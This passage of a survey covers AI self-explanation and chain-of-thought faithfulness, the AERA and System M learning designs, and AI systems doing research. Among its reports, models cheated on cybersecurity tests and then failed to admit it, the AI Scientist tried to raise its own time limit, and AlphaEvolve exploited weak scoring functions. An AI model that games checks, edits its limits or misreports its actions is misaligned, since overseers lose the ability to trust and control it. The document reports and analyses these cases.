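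Even informative reasoning can persuade a reader of something false. In another British test, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's actions for violations. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning, according to Exame. The number of records is unknown, and the two models are closely related and may share blind spots. In other tests, reading the reasoning revealed problems that the actions alone did not. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) calls written reasoning a very useful tool that is worth preserving. All of these results are compatible with that view, as long as nobody treats the reasoning as a complete record.

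### What models know about themselves

Young cites earlier work showing that language models can predict, to some extent, whether they will answer a question correctly. Lindsey and colleagues found part of a mechanism for this in Haiku. Features for "can't answer the question" are active by default, and a familiar name suppresses them. The model therefore names a sport when asked about Michael Jordan but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. When the researchers changed these features, the model acted as if it had information that it lacked, or lacked information that it had.

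In this case, the model's statement about itself depends on a real internal state. But that state may only track whether a name is familiar, which is a rough guide to whether the model knows the fact it was asked for. Haiku once invented a paper by a real researcher, apparently because recognising the name kept it from declining to answer.

Models also give unreliable accounts of actions they could look up. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that when AISI asked five leading models whether they had cheated in cybersecurity tests, they named their cheating and called it wrong less than half the time. Unlike Haiku's method of addition, these actions were visible in the test, so a lack of access to hidden computation is unlikely to be the main cause.

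### Explaining why a cost was necessary

An agent can report how many tokens it used without any self-knowledge, because it can read the number from a log. Suppose it reports that it used 8,000 tokens and needed the last 3,000 to check its algebra. A reader can compare the total with the log and see in the text whether the agent checked its algebra. But neither the log nor the text shows whether the check was needed, because that depends on what would have happened without it. When the agent says it needed the check, it may be repeating a reason that people often give for taking a long time, just as Haiku repeated the schoolbook method.

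In Young's tests of 12 models, there was no consistent relationship between the length of a model's reasoning and its faithfulness. OLMo-3-7B-Think wrote the most, with a median of 3,818 reasoning tokens, and had a faithfulness rate of 56.9%. GPT-OSS-120B wrote a median of 951 tokens and had a rate of 84.9%.

Experiments could test whether a model's explanation of why it used the tokens it did is true. Young describes a study in which researchers cut short or corrupted the reasoning of Claude models to see whether their answers changed. The effect varied a good deal between tasks. Researchers could combine this method with the model's own account by having it mark each step as necessary or optional, then rerunning the problems without one group or the other. If accuracy fell from 90% to 70% without the "necessary" steps and only to 89% without the "optional" ones, the model's account would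 contain real information about which steps its accuracy depended on. If removing similar amounts of either lowered accuracy to 80%, the account would be no use for identifying which steps mattered.

Success would still not prove that the model had examined its own computation, since another program might mark the steps equally well from the text alone. Outside programs already forecast agents' token use better than the agents do. To prove that it had, the model would have to outperform such a program, including when the true reason was unflattering, such as having used 3,000 tokens repeating itself.

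The most direct test would be to change a model's computation and see whether its explanation changes too. Researchers could train one copy of a model to add by carrying digits and another to add by estimating, without showing either copy an explanation, and then ask both how they add. For written reasoning, *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) proposes comparing selected sentences with attribution graphs of the computation behind them. This comparison depends on the graphs, which for most prompts are still too incomplete to establish whether a model's account is true.

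## AERA and System M: designs that put these abilities inside the learner

Some researchers think a system should choose variables, set sub-goals, manage resources and explain events as part of how it learns, and should keep learning while in use. Developers usually finish training a language model before anyone asks it to explain itself. A small experiment from 2021 illustrates the problem these researchers want to solve.

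### A balancing task with swapped controls

In *Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format* (2021), Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues tested five programs on the cart-pole task, a standard exercise in balancing an upright pole on a simulated cart. Every 0.02 seconds the program pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. It observes the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of turning. A trial ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 metres from the centre. The program succeeds when it averages 195 steps (3.9 seconds) per trial over 100 consecutive trials.

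Once a program had succeeded, the researchers swapped the commands, so that "left" pushed the cart right. When the program succeeded again, they restored the original commands. The physics stayed the same, so a program that detected the swap could simply have exchanged its two commands.

Every program's performance collapsed when the commands were first swapped, and retraining took a long time. The paper's abstract mentions only one program that retained its original skill when the commands returned to normal, a version of NARS (the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System). NARS treats every belief as provisional and adjusts it as evidence comes in. The other four programs used reinforcement learning.

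The discussion in the same paper reports better results for two of those four. The Q-learner, which estimates the value of each action in each state, and a neural-network version of it reached the success level faster after every swap. Both accounts can be true if the abstract refers to how well a program balanced right after a swap and the discussion refers to how quickly it recovered. The recovery may also have been faster because only the first phase included a slow start, when both programs chose every action at random. They gradually became less random, and the researchers did not reset this at the swaps.

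The evidence for NARS is also limited, because it had five runs while most of the others had 30. Eberding and colleagues justify the smaller number by saying that NARS behaves deterministically, although they also describe its early exploration as semi-random.

The designers supplied different knowledge to each program. For the Q-learner, they divided the four variables into 12, 6, 6 and 6 intervals, which gives 2,592 states. For NARS, they used four intervals per variable, or 256 states, with boundaries close to the upright position, where small differences matter most. They also gave NARS a third command that applied no force. Three of the programs could handle the variables without intervals.

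In another version of the test, the researchers added a signal that indicated whether the commands were swapped, which helped NARS and two of the others. Without the signal, the same four values require a push to the left in one phase and to the right in the next, so no fixed rule based on those values can work in both. After one push, a program could infer whether the commands were swapped by comparing the motion it expected with the motion it got, but these reinforcement learners estimated rewards or adjusted their actions without predicting motion. The researchers conclude that a learner should predict future states, not just rewards.

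### Learning without forgetting

Continual learning is the study of systems that keep learning new things without losing old ones. This is hard for neural networks because they use the same parameters for both. In one of the cart-pole tests, a network trained with swapped commands for 250 to 1,000 trials. The longer it trained, the worse it did when the original commands returned.

A well-known remedy from 2017, elastic weight consolidation, protects the parameters that matter most for the old task. It minimises

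(loss on the new task) + λ × [F₁(θ₁ − θ₁*)² + F₂(θ₂ − θ₂*)² + …],

where θ is a parameter, θ* is its value after the old task, and F estimates how much the old task depends on it. Suppose two parameters both start at 1, the new task's loss is (θ − 3)² for each, and λ is 1. If F is 10 for the first parameter, it only moves to about 1.2. If F is 0.1 for the second, it moves to about 2.8. The network learns mainly with the parameters it can spare.

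Protecting the old behaviour would not solve the cart-pole problem without the extra signal. The two phases require opposite pushes in the same state, so it would only slow down learning the new behaviour.

Newer methods let a model adapt while in use. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, list a dozen examples from 2025 and 2026. The examples include language models that train briefly on the problem they are solving, using a checker to select what they learn from, and robots that continue reinforcement learning after deployment.

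### How AERA builds and uses its rules

AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, stores its knowledge as thousands of small rules instead of one network, so it can change one rule without changing the others. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes the design and a working prototype.

People write a small starting program called the seed. It lists what the system can sense, such as an object's type and colour, and the commands it can give, such as "grab". It also contains the top-level goals and a few rules about what those commands do.

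A rule has the form "if A happens, B follows after a certain time". AERA looks for new rules when it is surprised, either because a prediction failed or because a goal came about unexpectedly. It searches its record of recent events for possible causes, on the assumption that causes come before effects, and turns each candidate into a rule. Most of these guesses will be wrong, so it keeps score:

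reliability = (correct predictions) / (all predictions + 1).

A rule that was right the only time it was used has a reliability of 0.5, while one that was right all nine times it was used has a reliability of 0.9. AERA deletes rules whose reliability falls too low.

The same process selects variables. In an example from the paper, the system is learning which buses go to the university. Two yellow buses on line 19 with different number plates go there, so it forms a version of the rule that ignores the plate. Yellow buses on lines 14 and 15 don't go there, so the line number matters. The system works out which variables are relevant, but it starts from a description of each bus by colour, line and plate.

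AERA predicts by chaining rules forward. If one rule links A to B and A has happened, it expects B, and if another rule links B to C, it expects C as well. It finds sub-goals by chaining rules backward. Suppose an interviewer points to a spot on a tabletop and asks for a cube to be put there, and the system's goal is to hear "thank you". The table below shows a simplified chain for this example, with an invented reliability of 0.9 for every rule.

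| Goal | Rule that leads to it | Sub-goal | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hear "thank you" | If the cube is at the spot, the interviewer says "thank you" | Cube at the spot | 0.90 |
| Cube at the spot | If the hand moves while holding the cube, the cube moves too | Hold the cube | 0.81 |
| Hold the cube | If the hand is at the cube and grabs, it holds the cube | Hand at the cube | 0.73 |
| Hand at the cube | If the system gives the "move hand" command, the hand moves | Give the command | 0.66 |

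Each likelihood is the product of the reliabilities so far, which makes longer chains count for less. The system then carries out the plan from the bottom up. It moves its hand to the cube, grabs it, moves it to the spot and lets go. Before committing to a sub-goal, the system chains forward to check whether reaching that sub-goal would make a more valuable goal fail. In the prototype, the researchers had written rules for moving and grabbing into the seed, but the system learned for itself that it could move an object by grabbing it first.

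AERA can't follow every chain, so it splits its work into many small jobs and ranks them. The ranking starts from

urgency = 1 − (time left) / (longest time left for any item + U),

where U is a constant that the designers set. Let the longest time left be 8 seconds and U be 2 seconds. A goal due in 2 seconds has an urgency of 0.8, and one due in 8 seconds has 0.2. AERA multiplies urgency by likelihood, so holding the cube within 2 seconds scores 0.8 × 0.81, or about 0.65. It then multiplies the result by a measure of how useful the rule has been for current goals and predictions. When computing power is short, low-ranking jobs wait or lapse.

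AERA schedules the learning of new rules in the same way. If the accuracy of a certain type of prediction falls from 90% to 60%, AERA gives explaining the failures a priority proportional to the 30-point drop. This scheduling is a hand-written form of metareasoning, since AERA ranks computations by formula without estimating what each would add.

AERA also has a way to deal with swapped controls. According to Eberding and colleagues, when rules that have long worked suddenly fail, the system treats the situation as changed, stores those rules separately, and brings them back when the old situation returns. The researchers had not yet tried AERA on the cart-pole task, so the experiment doesn't show how well this works.

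### Learning to conduct an interview

Nivel and colleagues tested the prototype by having it watch two people talk. Each person saw the other as an animated figure across a table with objects on it. Motion sensors and a speech recogniser turned their movements and words into data for AERA, which then took over either person's role.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Picking up and placing cubes and spheres | Recycling bottles, cans and other objects |
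| Language | A small set of sentence fragments | 100 words, with no grammar supplied |
| Time observed | About 2.5 minutes | About 20 hours |
| Turns observed | About 17 | About 8,000 |
| Errors afterwards | 0 | 0 |

In the second experiment, the system learned to put words in the right order, point at objects as it mentioned them, take turns and give suitable answers. It also learned to interrupt from seeing an interviewer cut off a long answer when time was running out. When its own interviewee deliberately talked for too long, it predicted that it would miss the deadline and interrupted.

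Learning to converse from 20 hours of observation is still impressive, even though conversation itself no longer is, because language models train on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime. But AERA had help. The speech recogniser was a finished commercial product, and the researchers limited its output to the 100 permitted words. The seed rewarded the interviewer for getting the other person to speak. AERA watched and talked to two of its developers, who knew what it was supposed to learn, and the development team judged the recordings. More complex language took 480 times as much observation, and the researchers acknowledge they had not shown that the design scales.

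They also say that AERA learned only from surprises, had difficulty with hidden causes, and lacked the curiosity to run its own experiments.

In *Causal Generalization via Goal-Driven Analogy*, Sheikhlar and Thórisson (2024) made AERA's rules more flexible. They used AERA to control a simulated robot arm, taught it one grip for a small cube and a wider one for a large cube, then gave it two spheres and a cylinder. The original AERA could not have planned a grasp for a sphere, because its rule specified a cube. The new version found that three of the rule's four conditions still held. It copied the rule without the shape condition, gave the copy 0.75 times the original's confidence, and tested it.

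Sheikhlar and Thórisson conclude that the system learned that size matters for choosing a grip. It did keep the right variable, but the test made that likely, because the method drops whatever doesn't match and every new object had an unfamiliar shape and a familiar size. With a cube of an unfamiliar size, it would presumably have dropped size, and only a failed grasp could have corrected it. In *Autonomous Causal Generalization* (2024), Sheikhlar adds a mechanism for learning from failures and compares the extended AERA with NARS. The thesis committee accepted the work but said that more complex and diverse examples would have strengthened it.

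### Does a learner have to explain things to itself?

AERA reflects a broader theory about learning. Thórisson (2021), in *The ‘Explanation Hypothesis’ in General Self-Supervised Learning*, argues that any system able to learn about many unfamiliar things without a teacher must generate explanations, if only for its own use.

1. The world contains more than a learner could ever list, so it keeps meeting new things and learns about them a piece at a time.
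2. To form a hypothesis about something new, it has to work out which parts of its knowledge are relevant. Nobody can do this in advance, so the learner must reason from what it observes to what might have caused it.
3. Some hypotheses will be wrong or will conflict. To decide which to keep, the learner needs arguments for and against each, and a coherent set of such arguments is an explanation.

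Suppose the cart in the cart-pole task moves right after the command "left". The commands may have been swapped, or something may have bumped the cart. If the command "right" then moves it left, a swap explains both movements, but a single bump does not. A learner that reasons this way needs two pushes to recover, whereas the reinforcement learners had to unlearn their old policies.

Thórisson argues that a learner that acquires knowledge bit by bit must be able to revise one piece in light of the evidence without redoing the rest, and that any process that does this is in effect reasoning. This is his answer to the objection that some method without reasoning might learn just as well. He answers a second objection, that a rabbit learns its way around a forest without explaining anything, by saying that the rabbit may use simple forms of the same reasoning without being able to inspect or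 communicate them. He wrote in 2021 that neural networks did not yet learn cumulatively at all, because their training ended before use.

The first reply protects the hypothesis but leaves less of it to test. If every process that weighs evidence for one piece of knowledge counts as explanation, the hypothesis is close to true by definition. The requirement that knowledge have separate parts that the learner can inspect and revise can still be tested. Neural networks meet it to some extent. Researchers who traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku found a feature for Texas that they could suppress on its own, but the researchers, not the model, identified it. A network that learned continually for years without being able to identify its own parts would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. AERA cannot settle the question, because its success would show at most that explanation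 is one way to learn, not the only way.

A system built like AERA has an advantage in explaining itself to people. It records rules as it applies them, so its explanation of a decision comes from the process that produced the decision, although the recorded rules can be false. Faithfulness tests on language models measure whether their explanations have this same link to the process behind a decision.

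### Systems A, B and M

Dupoux and colleagues start from how children learn. A toddler with a new toy may try things at random, watch another child or follow instructions, and switches between these methods without help. In AI, they argue, engineers do this switching by collecting the data, choosing the type of training and deciding when to move to the next stage.

The System M proposal, from March 2026, has three parts. System A learns by observation, as a network does when it predicts the next frame of a video. It can find useful variables in raw data, but it can't choose its data and has trouble telling causes from correlations. System B learns by acting and seeing what happens. It can discover new solutions but needs a great many attempts.

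System A and System B can each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. System A can give System B a short description of the situation in place of millions of pixels, and a world model in which to plan. It can also supply a curiosity reward based on its prediction errors. System B can turn a camera towards whatever System A predicts badly, or move an object to find out what causes what.

Imitation needs both observation and action. A robot watching a person pour water sees a moving arm from the outside, but it has to produce commands for its own differently shaped arm. It would need to play with its own arm to learn what its commands do, watch the person, and then match the person's movements to its own commands. Roboticists currently avoid this problem mostly by having people steer the robot remotely while it records the commands.

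System M is the controller. It receives a few summary signals, such as prediction error, uncertainty or a low battery, and responds by opening and closing connections between the senses, the memory, System A and System B. It does not process images or movements itself. The brain does something similar during sleep, when it largely shuts off the senses and muscles while it replays memories and learns from them. On the cart-pole task, a jump in prediction error could make System M switch System B from its usual actions to exploration.

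System M's rules would be hardwired, like a table that lists what to do for each combination of signals. To find good rules, Dupoux and colleagues suggest imitating evolution. An outer search would set the controller and the starting state of Systems A and B, let the system live and learn in a simulated world, score its life, and adjust the settings for the next one. Each life yields only one score, and they estimate that the search would take millions of lives with millions of data points each, or at least 10^12 data points in total. People would design only the simulated worlds and the scoring formula.

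### Do deployed models learn nothing?

The proposal is based on the claim that AI models learn "essentially nothing" once deployed. This is true of a typical language model's parameters, which stay the same however many conversations the model has.

But learning can also mean getting better at something through experience, and deployed models can do that within a prompt. TabPFN, the network that makes predictions from new tables without tuning, learns each table's patterns from the rows it receives as input. Language models can learn an invented rule from a few examples. Models lose what they learn this way once the prompt is gone, unless something saves it.

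Memory tools can save what an agent learns. Voyager, a Minecraft agent built on GPT-4, stored each program that worked and reused it in later tasks, though GPT-4's parameters never changed. An agent can also save facts and past mistakes as notes in files. Like AERA's rules, these notes are easy to inspect and correct one at a time. They help only if the agent finds the right note and applies it, and they cannot easily store a skill that is hard to put into words, such as recognising a face.

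Companies regularly update their models' parameters through continual training on new data, but people select the data and decide when to train, which supports the diagnosis. Self-play systems choose their own practice tasks, but many get worse after a few rounds, and people usually decide when to stop.

Dupoux and colleagues count prompting as work that users do, and they call the newer methods for adapting during use minor variations on a rigid system, compared with a child who learns an entire language. The literal claim is too strong for 2026, since an agent with a good memory can improve a great deal while in use. It is more defensible to say that these systems do not decide for themselves when to change their parameters, which data to use, or which kind of learning to apply.

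### What each design leaves to people

| Decision | AERA | Systems A, B and M |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | People name the basic ones; the system selects and combines them | System A would learn them from raw data |
| Top-level goals | People write them into the seed | People would write the formula that scores each life |
| Sub-goals | The system chains backward from its goals | System B would find them, using System A's predictions |
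| Time and computation | A fixed formula ranks the jobs | A fixed controller would switch between modes |
| Account of decisions | A record of the rules applied | Not specified |

AERA's great advantage is that it has been built. Its code is public, so outsiders can test it, but most of the work on OpenAERA's *Publications* page comes from the Icelandic groups that develop it. The project's home page, *Welcome to AERA*, calls it the only implemented system for bounded recursive self-improvement, meaning that it keeps improving itself within limits its designers set. Whether that is true depends on the definition, since self-play systems also improve themselves within limits for a while. The demonstrations involve a few objects whose properties people had named. In the 2013 version, rules could relate quantities only by linear functions such as y = ax + b, so the system would have had to approximate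 an inverse-square law like gravity in many small steps.

No one has demonstrated System M. Dupoux and colleagues call it a blueprint and think that fully autonomous learners of broad scope are probably decades away. Parts of it exist in other systems. Dreamer, for example, combines a learned world model with learning from action, but engineers fixed the order of its training. A hardwired controller is also a strange choice for a system meant to cope with the unexpected, because it can respond only to preset signals and switch only to preset modes. The researchers argue that a fixed controller can still support flexible learning, for instance by directing the learner's attention to a teacher, as they think happens in people.

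Keeping some parts of a learner fixed has a safety benefit. Nivel and colleagues prevent AERA from rewriting its top-level goals so that it cannot remove the limits its designers set. Dupoux and colleagues expect more adaptable systems to be harder to control, and suggest that people may need to audit or restrict System M. They also warn that a system driven by internal rewards could pursue them in harmful ways, as animals do in addiction.

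The two designs could in principle be combined, with a System A finding variables in video and AERA building rules from them. The pendulum experiments suggest this would be difficult, because the network's variables changed with every restart. AERA needs variables that keep their meaning, since a rule about grabbing a cube is useless if "cube" later refers to something else.

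## AI systems that do research: who picks the question

The designers of AERA and System M want learners that decide for themselves what to learn. Research is a hard test of this because a researcher has to find something worth knowing that nobody knows yet. Research involves choosing a question, breaking it into parts, doing the work and judging the result. Language models now do much of the middle two steps. How much of the judging people can leave to a computer depends on the field.

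### The AI Scientist and its time limit

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities, describes a system that went from an idea to a finished machine learning paper for about $15. People gave the system a small working experiment, called a template, in one of three areas, such as training a small language model. A language model proposed changes to the experiment and scored its own ideas for interest, novelty and feasibility. It searched a database of papers and dropped ideas that looked too similar to existing work. A coding assistant ran the experiments, the model wrote the paper, and an automated reviewer graded it by the standards of a machine learning conference.

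So people chose the field and the system chose a question within it, but its novelty filter was weak. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) found that the system classed well-known techniques as new. Five of its 12 experiments also failed because of coding errors. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025), 13 experts looked for the sources of 50 AI-written research documents and found that 24% paraphrased or borrowed heavily from existing work. A literature search can easily miss an old idea under a new name, much as R-Zero's penalty failed to catch reworded repeats of an exercise.

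*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) worked without templates. With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three papers the system had written to a workshop at a leading conference. Reviewers gave one of them scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as agreed. People had chosen the workshop and picked the three papers from a larger batch, so they still did part of the judging. The team thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

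The first version also gave an early example of an AI system trying to change its own time limit. The developers had capped how long each experiment could run. When some experiments took too long, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

Suppose an experiment needs 150 minutes and the limit is 120. The system can find the slow part of the code and rewrite it to cut the running time by a fifth, or it can just change one number to raise the limit. Either change removes the error, and nothing favors the harder one unless the system is penalized for extra time. A time limit is a crude substitute for such a penalty, and it stops working if the system can change the limit.

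The episode can be explained without any desire for more resources, since language models learn to fix whatever causes an error. But it does mean that a separate program, which the system cannot edit, has to enforce the budget. The developers recommended running such systems in a sandbox, a closed environment with restricted permissions. Even within a fixed budget, a system can have a lot of control over its resources by deciding which experiments to spend time on.

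### AlphaEvolve and the scoring function

With AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, people choose the question and express it as code. They supply a starting program, mark the parts that may change, and write a scoring function, a second program that tests each candidate and returns a number. AlphaEvolve then repeats a loop:

1. It picks earlier programs from a database, favouring high scores but keeping some variety.
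2. A language model reads them and proposes changes to the code.
3. The scoring function tests the new program.
4. The program and its score go into the database.

One of its problems was the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions the answer is six, as with coins on a table. A list of points, none of them at the centre, gives a valid arrangement if

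(smallest distance between any two points) ≥ (largest distance of any point from the centre).

The test is whether points on a circle of radius 1 are all at least 1 apart. Six evenly spaced points pass because neighbors are exactly 1 apart, but seven fail because neighbors are only about 0.87 apart. The same test works in 11 dimensions, where AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record.

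The few lines of code in the scoring function both define the question and score every answer, so the language model can be wrong most of the time. If one proposal in a thousand is an improvement, 10,000 proposals yield about ten, and the scoring function identifies them. Without it, a person would have to find those ten among 10,000 plausible programs.

A pass-or-fail test would guide the search poorly, because 593 spheres with one tiny overlap would score no better than a random arrangement. The search would have the same problem as random play in Montezuma's Revenge. People can avoid this by writing a score that gives credit for near misses, for instance by measuring the total overlap.

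Researchers also have to write the scoring function carefully. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and found that it sometimes exploited gaps in the scoring function instead of solving the problem. For example, if a problem requires spheres not to overlap, a check that tolerates rounding errors can accept arrangements in which they overlap slightly.

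### Research ideas before and after the work

Most research questions have no scoring function, so researchers have to guess which ideas will work. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had 49 experts in language processing write one idea each and a language model write others on the same topics. They put all the ideas into the same format and style, and 79 experts reviewed them without knowing which were the model's. On a ten-point scale, the model's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84.

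The model generated 4,000 ideas per topic, about 95% of which were near-duplicates of others. An automated ranking chose the best of the remaining ideas.

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same researchers tested whether the ideas worked. They randomly assigned 43 of the ideas to other experts, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and writing a short paper. New reviewers then scored the papers. Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty and overall quality, and the AI ideas no longer scored higher.

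The experiments revealed weaknesses in the written proposals, such as a method that did no better than a simpler one. Selection may have added to the drop. Software that picks the best of many candidates from their descriptions favours those that sound better than they are, just as the winner of a long AutoML search owes part of its score to luck. The human ideas had not gone through such a large selection.

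Both studies used a model from 2024 and covered only language processing, so they are weak evidence of how good current models' ideas are. They are better evidence that reviewers cannot reliably judge a research idea from its description, whether a person or a model wrote it. Another language model that ranks ideas from their descriptions has the same weakness.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test in which Claude had to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. These steps were sub-goals within projects that people had already chosen.

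### An attempt on the Riemann hypothesis in August

In mathematics, a computer can check a finished proof, however strange the idea behind it. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. A standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers and misses by only 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026). The hypothesis limits this error for every large x to at most

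√x × log(x) / (8π),

which is about 1.1 million when x is a trillion. In its original form, it states that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line.

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an attempt with very little human guidance. Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which are copies of the model working on parts of the task. Two developed the key ideas, and 13 gave them ideas. Another 30 tried to find new ideas and failed, 13 checked the arguments, and the last two helped write the paper.

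They proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from a record of 41.6%, but did not prove the hypothesis itself. Sumner chose the question, and Claude broke it into parts and did the work. Claude also did much of the judging, using subagents to look for counterexamples, search 54 papers for earlier versions of the result and prove it again from scratch. Two mathematicians at Anthropic then validated the paper, and Claude worked with another employee on a version that a computer could check.

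In a sense Claude also changed the question, since Sumner had asked for the whole hypothesis and got a partial result. But mathematicians had been raising the 41.6% figure for decades, so Claude did not have to work out that it was worth improving.

Claude was worse at deciding how long to continue. Sumner's later messages were mostly encouragement, such as "keep going", and Anthropic thinks they helped Claude get past its initial doubt that it could make progress. So a person with no expertise in the subject made the most important resource decision, which was to continue after 650 failures.

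### What Alpöge guided in November

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof builds on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

Stepanov's method limits the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial that is zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros. If every solution is a zero of multiplicity ten, meaning it counts ten times, there can be at most 100 solutions. Stepanov established the multiplicity with a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. The new proof replaces multiplicity with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts.

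Accounts differ on who thought of the chain. Freedom Bunker credits Claude, while Hindustan Times reports that Alpöge found it and Claude worked out how long it had to be. In his statement, quoted in Hot Air's *Mathematician Claims to Have Solved the Riemann Hypothesis With AI Help* (2026), Alpöge writes that he had been trying to combine two ideas from a toy version of the problem. He says he "guided us to the right situation analogous to that toy setting", and that Claude "far outpaced" him from there.

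His statement can't settle the matter, because he admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out and relied on a machine-written summary of them. He also has not published his prompts or how much computation he used, as Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* notes. He clearly chose the problem, which he had prepared for since his student days, and steered Claude towards the right setting. Claude did most of the detailed work near the end.

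### How Lean checked 17 million lines

Alpöge published the proof only as Lean code. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from basic axioms by fixed rules. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that the kernel is a conventional program that applies its rules literally, so this is not a case of one AI trusting another.

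The proof has 17 million lines in 175,187 modules. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the mathematician Andrew Sutherland confirmed that every module passed and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Independent checkers, including one written in a different programming language, also accepted the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* reports that two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

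Lean's kernel can confirm that the code proves the statement at the top, but not that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean community therefore used two separate tools to compare the statement with the definition already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and the two matched. To trust the result, people have to read one short definition instead of 17 million lines of code.

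This settles whether the proof is correct but not what mathematicians can learn from it. When Alpöge had the argument written out as ordinary text, it ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called unreadable. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* predicts that mathematicians will spend months looking for insights in the proof.

### Lemmas as sub-goals

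A lemma is a result that mathematicians prove to help prove something else, so it is a sub-goal. Any long proof contains many lemmas. If learned systems could not generate sub-goals, someone else must have supplied the lemmas in both of these results.

Alpöge could have supplied a few of the most important ones. But he has not mastered large parts of the argument, so he almost certainly did not plan them lemma by lemma. His published timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, and 175,187 modules in those six weeks would be over 4,000 a day. Many modules are surely routine, so their number is a poor measure of how many good ideas the proof needed. The August result is much smaller but is better evidence, because Sumner could not have supplied the mathematics. The claim that learned systems cannot generate sub-goals is therefore false in mathematics.

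Lean makes sub-goals easier to find than in a game. To prove a theorem T, a model can state two lemmas, A and B, leave their proofs blank, and write only the argument that derives T from them. If Lean accepts that argument, the model only has to prove A and B. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent gets no confirmation in advance that two keys and a rope will be enough to finish the level.

However, Lean accepts bad plans as well as good ones. Lemma A might be false, or it might just restate the theorem T, which would make the plan valid but useless. Finding lemmas that are true and easier to prove than the theorem takes judgement, and a finished proof shows that the model and its user together had enough. Neither result shows that a model can find good sub-goals when the top-level goal is vague, such as "find out something useful about sepsis".

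### What it means for Claude to lead

Research on AI itself offers a test outside pure mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the estimate uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI. These are four of its six levels:

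| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large portions of a task, under close human direction |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises |
| AL5, fully autonomous | Identifies the problem, decides what work it needs, and develops, tests and deploys a solution |

Even when Claude leads the research, a person has written the prompt, so people normally still choose the question. Anthropic found no area of its research at AL5.

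The company used its own models to rate the work from internal records, including Slack messages. Small errors in such ratings can matter a good deal. Suppose Claude really led 20% of the work, and the rating model recognised 90% of those cases but also wrongly counted 10% of the rest. It would report

0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%.

But the same errors in February would have produced a figure of at least 10%, not under 1%. Much of the increase is therefore probably real, unless borderline cases have become more common. They may have, because more than 90% of the work is now at AL3 or above, and the line between close direction and supervision is vague.

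The records may also be biased towards whatever people write down. If a researcher spends a week thinking about what to try and then sends Claude one sentence, the records show only that sentence and a lot of work by Claude. A rating model from the same family could also misjudge the quality of the work in the same ways Claude does. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

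METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. This fits with Claude doing much more of the work, but a measure of speed doesn't show who leads the research. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

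OpenAI's *Research acceleration* suggests that a single success rate for AI agents obscures large differences between tasks. The company estimates that its agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

### Which parts people still hold

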